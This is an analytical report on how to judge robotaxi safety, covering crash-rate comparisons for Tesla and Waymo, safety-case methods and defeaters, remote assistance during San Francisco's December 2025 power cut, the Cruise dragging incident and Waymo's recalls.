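Waymo is unusual in publishing the data this comparison needs. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and ten by Zoox, but neither company released its driverless mileage, so outsiders could not calculate their crash rates. The same problem affects newer services. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's car without a steering wheel. That record could be good or terrible, depending on how far the cars drove.

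How Tesla's earlier robotaxis compare with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Tesla launched them in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. Electrek compared nine crashes between July and November with a total of about 500,000 miles, or one crash every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, or one about every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. Tesla's rate was therefore about nine times the human rate for police-reported crashes, and about three and a half times the rate that includes unreported ones.

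Both figures may make Tesla look worse than it is, because the nine crashes include a collision with an animal and a bump while reversing at 6 mph. If only 22% of the nine were serious enough for a human driver to report, the share IIHS found for other companies, Tesla had about two such crashes where human drivers would have had one. The 95% confidence interval would then run from a quarter of the human rate to seven times that rate. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives a higher count, but more crash reports cannot settle the comparison with human drivers while the severity of the crashes is unclear. Fortune (2026) notes that Tesla had withheld the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information.

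In July 2026 Tesla instead changed the outcome it reported. It said on an earnings call that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have had about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 29% chance of having no injury crashes. Tesla's claim also doesn't rule out crashes it didn't consider notable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of the company, counts about three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the reports to NHTSA.

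Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, in October, would be much better evidence if its counts are right. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short machine-written news item, reports no injuries or airbag deployments in 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles). Human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance. With no injury crashes against an expected nine, the upper limit on Tesla's injury-crash rate is 3/9 of the human rate, so Tesla could claim at least two-thirds fewer injury crashes.

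But the injury count conflicts with one of Tesla's filings. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report to NHTSA about a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas in September at about 29 mph. One of its two passengers said they had sought medical care, and the filing classes the case as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may have left the crash out because the injury was only alleged, though Waymo counts alleged injuries. Counting one injury crash would raise the upper limit from 33% to 53% of the human rate. That would still be a good result, but one disputed injury should not change a safety claim that much.

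It is also unclear who was driving. Motorhead puts Tesla's fully driverless mileage at nearly two million by the end of September, so a monitor may have been on board for some of the 3.1 million miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the company's December total included supervised driving. Motorhead also found five Tesla crashes in which a person was steering remotely, although the company reported its automated system as engaged in all five. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox included no such case. When crashes like these are counted, a record meant to describe the software also reflects the remote driver's skill.

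Tesla publishes much larger totals for its supervised Full Self-Driving system. Because a person and the machine drive together, these totals don't measure how the machine would drive alone. Tesla cautions that the American average it uses for comparison depends on assumptions about unreported crashes and the mix of vehicles.

### When a lower total hides a shifted risk

Koopman and Widen argue that even if every count were accurate, a clearly lower total would be insufficient because it ignores who gets hurt. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Goodall's less extreme example is a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall by moving risk onto people who never chose to ride in it.

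A driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot cite 40 years of careful driving to show that he was not negligent. Koopman and Widen want the same rule for a computer driver, however many lives its fleet has saved. They accept that lower total harm is necessary, but they would also limit negligent driving and the shifting of risk from some people to others, and require conformance to safety standards.

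One reply, also used to defend the average-driver standard, is that delay leads to more deaths. A 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves found that releasing vehicles only slightly safer than people would usually save more lives than waiting for much better ones. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. More than 39,000 Americans died on the roads in the year the neurosurgeon describes.

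Schneier contrasts this with a forthcoming book on driving intelligence, one of whose authors argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. That objection misreads how trials work, because patients die in many cancer trials and oversight committees compare deaths among treated and untreated patients. But those committees also look for harm in particular groups, and may restrict a drug that helps most patients and injures some. The medical comparison therefore supports Koopman and Widen as well as the surgeon.

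A more direct reply is to check whether risk has shifted from passengers to other road users. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, those involving cyclists 86% below and those involving motorcyclists 82% below. There is no sign that Waymo's passengers gained at the expense of these groups, so on present evidence the simplest version of the objection is wrong for Waymo on city streets.

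The objection still applies to smaller groups. Koopman and Widen list road workers, children, people with disabilities and people with darker skin among those who might bear more risk, and Waymo's published categories do not separate them. Even with perfect records, a problem would take a long time to detect. Suppose human drivers injure someone in a certain group once every 100 million miles. Over the distance in Waymo's whole record, we would expect human drivers to cause 2.7 injuries and a fleet with double the risk to cause about five. But a count of five is compatible with a true average as low as 1.6, so nobody could distinguish the doubled risk from chance.

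This leaves a disagreement about what to do while the numbers are small. Forbidding any added risk to any group could delay a large benefit for everyone over an increase that nobody can measure. Ignoring small groups until the figures are statistically significant would make them wait for enough of their members to get hurt. It seems more sensible to use the total to decide whether a service may continue, and to fix any recognisable pattern of harm as a defect without waiting for statistical proof. Koopman and Widen point out that when robotaxis repeatedly crash at emergency scenes, the public will demand a repair before anyone has worked out whether human drivers do worse.

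### The officer in the crash record

A crash total says even less about a single judgement. Suppose officers direct traffic more often than in the earlier example, so that a robotaxi meets one every 20,000 miles. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody publishes the real one. To show with 95% confidence that a car mishandles fewer than one such encounter in 1,000, the formula for a clean record requires

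3 / 0.001 = 3,000 encounters without a mistake

3,000 × 20,000 = 60 million miles

Encountering 3,000 officers would take about 60 million miles of driving, less than a quarter of what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Its cars covered about 16 million miles a month over the preceding nine months, so at that rate the fleet would need less than four months. A company with two million driverless miles would need to drive 30 times as far as it already has.

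Somebody would also have to know whether the cars read the officers correctly, which crash data cannot show. On the same assumption, Waymo's cars have met about 13,600 officers. Suppose they misread one in ten, and one mistake in 1,000 injured somebody. The cars would have made about 1,360 mistakes but caused only one or two injury crashes, in a record that already contains about 183. The reduction in injury crashes would stay at 82%. Other errors of judgement can also go unrecorded in crash data. Waymo's filing listed no collisions when its cars drove past stopped school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

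To count such mistakes, a company would have to find every encounter with an officer in its vehicles' recordings, including those its software failed to recognise, and have people judge what the car should have done. Unclear gestures would be harder to judge than clear ones, and much rarer. If one encounter in 50 involves an unclear gesture, showing the same failure rate for those encounters alone would take 3 billion miles, or about 16 years at Waymo's recent pace.

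## Building and reviewing the safety case

Crash records, scenario tests and examination drives each give partial evidence of how a car would respond to a police officer. The developer combines this evidence in a safety case, which the new UN rules require. A reviewer can then look for anything the developer has assumed without testing.

### How claims, arguments and evidence fit together

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". Evidence may be a test report, an analysis or a driving record, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Developers split a broad claim into subclaims, and split those again, until they can support each one directly with evidence. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal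 Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols, so that a reviewer can trace any claim to the documents that support it.

Rushby separates two kinds of step in this tree because reviewers have to check them differently. In a reasoning step, subclaims support a claim, and the reviewer checks whether the subclaims, if all true, would guarantee the claim. In an evidential step, evidence supports a claim, and the reviewer judges how strongly. Test results, for example, show little until the developer also describes how engineers chose the tests and provides records showing that they tested the same software that is on the road.

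### A small safety case for the officer

Suppose a developer claims that, within its ODD, its car obeys a police officer directing traffic at a junction. The developer first has to define "obeys". It could mean that the car follows a clear signal within five seconds once its path is free, and gets help within 30 seconds if the signal is unclear. (Both times are invented.) The claim then needs at least six subclaims:

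| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt to raise |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the officer in time to act | Track tests in rain, darkness and crowds; a search of fleet recordings for officers the software missed | Did people search the recordings, or did the software that missed the officers also choose the clips? |
| It distinguishes people with authority from people without | Paired tests with an officer and a newspaper seller in a yellow vest | Do the tests cover the uniforms of every city in the ODD? |
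| It works out whom the gesture addresses and what it means | A comparison with the answers of a panel of competent drivers | Did the actors in the clips wave more clearly than tired officers do? |
| It follows a clear signal even when the light contradicts it | Staged encounters at a closed junction | Did the neighbouring cars move off too, so that the car could simply have followed them? |
| It recognises an unclear signal and gets help within 30 seconds | Logs of requests for remote assistance | The logs contain only cases in which the software registered its own uncertainty. What about the others? |
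| The software on the road is the software that engineers tested | Version records | Has an update since then changed how the car detects people? |

A reviewer should also check that the six subclaims together establish the main claim, by trying to imagine a junction where all six are true and the car still disobeys. For example, if two officers give contradictory signals, the car could detect both officers, recognise their authority and interpret their gestures correctly, yet follow the wrong one. The developer would then have to add a seventh subclaim about conflicting instructions or narrow the main claim to junctions with one officer.

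Safety engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. The two officers are an undercutting defeater, while the actors' unusually clear waving would be an undermining one.

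San Francisco's experience provides a rebutting defeater. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport and emergency agencies describe what firefighters do when an automated vehicle gets in their way. They may first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may let the firefighters move it themselves. The agencies give no success rate for the hand signals, but firefighters would have little need for the later steps if the signals always worked. A developer with cars in the city would have to record this doubt and answer it with data.

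### Two standards and one company's criteria

UL 4600 helps developers build such a case mainly through prompts, which Wagner and Carlan sum up as "Have you considered this?" It also lists mistakes that other developers have made. It doesn't set pass marks or prescribe a design. A prompt about people who direct traffic would make it harder to forget the officer, but the developer would still decide how well the car has to respond to her. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard defines "safe" as having a risk that is acceptable according to the safety case itself, which leaves whoever writes the case a lot of latitude.

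ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) treats it as a complement to UL 4600. In the paper's comparison, UL 4600 supplies the structure of claims and reasoning, while ISO/TS 5083 adds system-level safety principles, risk criteria, validation metrics and layers of verification to the development process. A developer that uses both gets a more complete method, but still has to choose and defend the failure rate it would accept for officers' signals.

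Waymo has published more about how it makes this kind of decision than most of its competitors. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, set out the company's general approach, which looks for hazards in the car's hardware and software architecture, in its driving and in the operation of the service. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, then listed 12 criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. They cover:

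- **Engineering:** hazard analysis, cybersecurity, and verification of the written requirements.
- **Predicted harm:** collision avoidance compared with a reference driver, collision rates compared with a human benchmark, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and performance in situations that could cause severe injury.
- **Conduct in traffic:** compliance with the rules of the road, and "impeded progress", which means improper stops, slow driving and strandings.
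- **Handling of problems:** the worst plausible outcome of each software bug, the number of unresolved risks, and monitoring of the fleet after release.

The officer's wave could come under both conduct criteria. For behaviours it prioritises, Waymo compares the success rate per encounter, which crash records don't provide, with a target. The criterion for impeded progress includes delays to other vehicles, so a car that never hit anyone but regularly blocked junctions could count against a release.

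Waymo does not publish the targets in this list. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should agree on metrics before they agree on minimum values. That order makes sense, since companies that count strandings differently can't share a limit on them. But without the targets, outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not how demanding it is. Waymo does fix its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

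The company also doesn't combine the results into one score. Methodology owners, each responsible for one method, report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which recommends a decision to an internal Safety Board. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has sometimes blocked a release. Avoiding a single score is reasonable because nobody has a common scale for comparing the risk of a cyberattack with the risk of delaying an ambulance, but it leaves the outcome to the judgement of people who work for the company.

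The board can approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the ODD, starting with part of the fleet, limiting total mileage or sending fewer cars to a city with less familiar weather. These limits reduce the expected harm even if the software is no better. For example, if a fault causes one injury every million miles, cutting the fleet's mileage from ten million to one million reduces the expected number of injuries from about ten to about one.

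### What outside reviewers check

Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and need not come from outside the company. Experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the safety case, and the assessor's report states how far the case conforms to the standard without revealing its contents. In the officer example, an assessor might confirm that every subclaim has a test report attached without watching any of the clips to check that the answers marked correct are right.

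TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes. Waymo (2025) reported in November that the auditors had reviewed its policies for creating and managing safety cases and had interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. The auditors found that the safety case programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and an industry group's best practice. They also spent several days observing remote assistance and checked its training and working practices against another guide from the same group.

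These audits are evidence that Waymo has a consistent process and follows it, but they don't establish that any particular claim about its cars is true, because the auditors weren't testing the driving. Waymo's description also mentions no test of whether remote assistants could cope with a surge in requests, which became a problem the following month.

In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman adds that an assessment has limited value if managers can ignore it. He asks whether the assessor's opinion is put in writing, and whether a negative opinion blocks the release or is only added to a list of suggestions. These questions are also useful for internal reviewers. Waymo's safety case team works separately from the people who developed its safety methods, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. This reduces the chance of people reviewing their own work, but the company still makes the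 final decision.

### Where a convincing case can be wrong

#### An incomplete list of hazards

A developer usually lists hazards and then argues that it has dealt with each one. Even if the reasoning is sound, the list may be incomplete because of the semantic gap between intended and specified behaviour. Machine learning doesn't remove this gap, and its results can be erratic. In an example from Burton and colleagues, software rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame, but 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign in the next, although the two frames look the same to a person.

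Hazards can also arise from ordinary things in an unusual combination. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go, but it should stay stopped for the worker until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A hazard list might include people, poles and stop signs and still not distinguish these two cases.

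Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by restricting where the car drives, confining machine learning to well-defined functions, and adding independent sensors and plausibility checks. Traffic lights could also transmit their state to the car. Each measure either limits what the car can do or adds cost. Some would not help with the officer, and a light that reliably transmitted "red" would give the car more reason to ignore her.

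The developer can at least collect evidence about how incomplete its list is. Waymo's criteria include the rate at which testers discover new situations that could cause severe injury. If that rate isn't falling, many more probably remain. Wagner and Carlan also recommend giving each claim an indicator that would show if the claim was false. For the claim about the officer, this might be the number of times someone had to walk up to a stationary car.

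#### Reviewers who look for confirmation

A reviewer who expects the car to be safe tends to ask whether the evidence fits that belief. Rushby recommends asking how much better the evidence fits the claim than its opposite. One measure, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, is

weight of evidence = log₁₀ [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. Suppose a car moves off correctly in a series of tests. If it can read the officer's gesture, the chance of this result is 90%. If it can't, it might still have an 80% chance of the same result by following neighbouring cars as they move off. The weight is then log₁₀ (0.9/0.8), or only 0.05. If the testers keep the other cars still, the chance of a misleading pass might fall to 1%, and the weight rises to 1.95.

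A reviewer who started at 50% confidence in the claim would reach 53% after the tests with moving traffic and 99% after the tests without it. The car's performance was the same in both. (The probabilities are invented, and in practice Rushby suggests using such sums to train one's judgement instead of relying on the exact numbers.)

Rushby illustrates the same mistake with a philosopher's example. Alice sees a clock showing two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right by luck. Similarly, if a car follows the neighbouring traffic instead of the officer, the developer's claim that it obeyed the officer would be true in every test but false at the first junction where the car was alone.

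*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal for more rigorous safety arguments, keeps the structure of claims and evidence but also requires reviewers to search systematically for such possibilities, which it calls defeaters. It also encourages countercases, which argue that the system is unsafe. The developer has to answer each doubt with evidence, change the claim or change the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows an assessor's doubts in the diagram, so later readers can see which ones remain.

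An Assurance 2.0 case also contains side claims, which state the conditions under which an argument works, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains. Rushby wants the subclaims to imply the claim, whereas Wagner and Carlan accept that arguments in safety cases usually only make their conclusions more likely. Rushby's standard is hard to meet when the claim is about judgement. If the developer infers from the car's success with 200 gestures that it will interpret any officer's signals correctly, they need a side claim that those 200 represent every gesture that matters, which nobody can prove. The stricter standard is still useful because it forces the developer to write that claim down, where a reviewer can challenge it. Under the looser standard, the developer could leave it out.

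#### Evidence with a shared assumption

Several kinds of evidence can appear to support one another when they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose simulation, track tests and a set of labelled clips would each wrongly pass a car that misreads officers one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But all three may use gestures recorded from the same few actors. Suppose there is a 5% chance that those gestures differ from real ones in a way that hides the fault from every test. The chance becomes

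0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

This is about 50 times higher, and a fourth test with the same actors would barely reduce it. Filming real officers in another city would reduce it much more. Rushby suggests that independent items of evidence should each support their own claim, and that the developer should analyse dependent items together. In the officer's case, "the recorded gestures resemble those that officers use" should be a separate claim with its own evidence.

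### When a judgement cannot be validated

If a developer concludes that it can't support one of the subclaims well enough, it has three main ways to avoid relying on the car's judgement.

The first is to exclude the situation from the ODD. Developers can't exclude police officers altogether, but they can keep cars away from places where officers are known to be working. San Francisco sends companies messages telling them to avoid the area around an emergency. This works only if the company acts on the message quickly and can move the cars already there.

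A second option is to stop in a minimal risk condition, which is often right for a few seconds. But a stopped car can block a junction, so the safety case then needs evidence about how long cars stay stopped and whom they delay, as well as how rarely they crash.

The remaining option is to ask a remote human assistant. People can use common sense in situations that no engineer foresaw, and Koopman doubts that robotaxis could currently operate widely without such help. But the developer then has to validate the assistant's role too. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the important question is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together.

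### Validating the remote assistant

Koopman explains that this combination works only if the car detects that it needs help. The assistant must also understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and avoid mistakes that the car can't correct. Detecting the need for help is hard because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations missing from their training data. A car that misread the officer's "stop" as "go" with high confidence wouldn't contact the assistant.

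#### Delay and workload

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares seven American companies' answers to questions about remote assistance. Average one-way connection delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. No federal standard limits this delay. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance.

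The connection delay probably matters less when an assistant is advising a stopped car. Waymo (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. Even while a stopped car waits for advice, the officer may change her signal. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene, about a hundred times the connection delay.

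Waiting for a free assistant can take even longer. Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time. None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often assistants help their cars, so outsiders can't calculate how busy they are. An invented example shows why the figure matters. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, who take 30 seconds over each request and can therefore answer 40 a minute. If each car drives for an hour between requests, about 13 arrive per minute and there is almost no queue. If a power cut shortens that hour to 15 minutes, the assistants can't keep up, and the average wait settles at about

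800/40 − 15 = 5 minutes

The team needs 20 minutes to answer one request from every car. Each car drives for 15 of those minutes and waits for the other 5, so about 200 cars would be standing still at any moment. In ordinary operation the same team would be idle two-thirds of the time, and a reviewer who looked only at its usual response times would find nothing wrong.

#### A limited view and a wrong answer

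The assistant sees the junction through the car's cameras and may have missed what happened before the request. Koopman's examples include a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier. An assistant who connects as a police officer lowers her arm may not know that the officer has just stopped the traffic.

A school bus incident in Austin shows what can follow from a remote assistant's mistake. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the American transport accident investigators, an empty Waymo stopped on 12 January for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles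 also passed the bus, so the error was not unique to automation, but the Waymo had correctly stopped before it asked for help.

The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That protection is weakest when the car most needs help, because a car that can't tell whether a bus's signals are active has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about them. Markey asks in his report whether this assistant held an American driving licence, since about half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need only a local licence. The assistant was in Michigan, however, so employing only assistants in the United States would not have prevented the mistake. The preliminary report doesn't determine the cause.

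A developer could measure such errors by sending assistants recorded scenes with known answers during their normal shifts, including busy ones. Suppose the car refers one in five encounters with officers to an assistant, and assistants misjudge one in 200 of those. Their mistakes alone would then affect one encounter in 1,000, which is the whole allowance in the previous section's example.

### The San Francisco power cut

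On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars can cross without help, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe, and wait for the answer. The times below come from the city agencies' comments and Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

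| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts sending cars back to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
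| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their units; at 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold to the company |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about automated vehicles than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help. (Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.) More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

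The city's agencies acknowledge that their records can't precisely separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Most emergency calls that day had nothing to do with automated vehicles. But the records show that three fallbacks deteriorated together. Cars stopped and waited for assistants, the assistants had a backlog, and the hotline that responders needed to get the cars moved was slow. A safety case that treated these as independent protections would have greatly underestimated the risk.

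Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the trouble to the scale of the outage and a spike in confirmation requests. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo pointed out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In the later filing, it said the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking to address.

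Koopman, by contrast, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. In a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he described the failure as "entirely foreseeable". Earlier evidence supports that description. He and Widen had already asked in a 2024 paper what would happen if a disaster cut power to traffic signals, and in June 2025 San Francisco's dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. An earlier suspension would probably have helped, though not immediately, because cars without passengers still have to park or drive home through the same dark junctions.

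During the power cut, police also had to direct traffic at junctions where the signals had failed, so a situation that might affect one trip in 10,000 on a normal day affected many cars at once. A developer who had estimated demand for remote assistance from average days would have planned for too few assistants.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there cross with fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it moves decisions from the assistants back to the software. The safety case now has to show that the software crosses safely when nobody confirms its decision. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence of that, because assistants may have approved some of the hardest ones. Even 7,000 unassisted crossings without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that the software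 makes fewer than one mistake in about 2,300 crossings.

Even with more staff and better alerts, assistants would still handle each car separately. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have to decide which car to move first. That is hard for an assistant who sees only one car's cameras. Mary Cummings, who has studied automation and expertise, told Insurance Journal that the event showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operation.

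San Francisco's agencies want the state to require emergency plans that grow with each fleet, and to let cities test them in tabletop and on-road exercises. An exercise with several hundred simultaneous requests for help could provide direct evidence for the subclaim that a car gets help within 30 seconds. It should also include a loss of the mobile network, which an earthquake could easily cause. The cars could not then contact assistants, and would have to interpret the officers' signals by themselves or stay where they were.

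## Monitoring after release and acting on failures

A safety case contains predictions about how a fleet will behave, and the operator can check them once the cars are on the road. Crash records miss most errors of judgement, so the operator also has to collect other records and have people review them.

### What to watch

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Errors that ended in contact | A car that passes a school bus without touching anyone |
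| Near misses, such as hard braking and small gaps | A car that moved when it should have waited, if somebody was in the way | The same mistake on an empty road |
| Traffic violations | Passing a school bus, entering a closed lane | Lawful but unhelpful driving, such as waiting at a red light while an officer waves |
| Requests for remote assistance | Situations that the software registers as unclear | Confident mistakes |
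| Reports from police, fire crews, schools and passengers | A blocked fire engine, an ignored hand signal | Errors that nobody saw or knew how to report |

Every record here except the first can reveal an error that harmed no one, but somebody usually has to watch the recording to recognise it. For example, an automatic search for violations will flag a car that crosses on red because an officer waved it through, but it will miss a car that stays at the light despite the officer's signal.

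Regulators see less than operators do. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require a report when a driverless car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which should help in that state.

A crash report can also leave open whether a vehicle used good judgement. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, and there were other children, a crossing guard and more double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution. Waymo said that its car braked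 from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the human would also have been driving at about 17 mph, so it can't show whether that speed was too fast for that street at that time of day.

Outside reports also let an operator estimate how much its own monitoring misses, by a method that biologists use to count fish:

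estimated total = (errors the operator found × errors the school found) / errors both found

Suppose an operator finds 30 times its cars passed a school bus, the school district's bus cameras record 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20/12 = 50. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 more went unnoticed. The formula assumes the lists are independent. If both tend to include the most obvious cases, the true total is higher.

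### What Cruise's car did after the impact

The best-known failure of a robotaxi after release happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the lane. In this crash, the car needed to keep track of a person its sensors had just detected in front of it and no longer detected clearly. Most people would realise she might be under the car, even if they had never been in such a crash.

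Tests that score each run only as "crash" or "no crash" don't measure what the car does after contact. A better test would continue after contact with a dummy under the car, then repeat the scenario with a light scrape and nobody on the ground. The car should stay where it is in the first version and may move out of the lane in the second.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after similar crashes. The change did not limit where the cars could drive, but California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, which made the case look like an unavoidable collision that someone else had caused. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

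### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it usually carries out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive. Five of its recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 concern judgement. The counts for the first three come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. The count for the two filed in November comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

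| Failure | Recall | Vehicles or systems | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | New software |
| Driving on into floodwater | 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Restrictions on where and when the cars drive; final remedy to follow |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | New software, plus measures to keep cars away from planned closures |
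| Entering closed freeway lanes | 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy to follow |
| Moving off after stopping for an officer | November 2026 | 4,488 | New software |

#### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a bus showing both signals. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its far side, close to children who were getting off.

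NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. The agency knew of only one incident, but it judged that similar ones had very probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when buses pick up and drop off children. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would do so and whether it had a fix.

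Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus, and moved the car to let the bus through.

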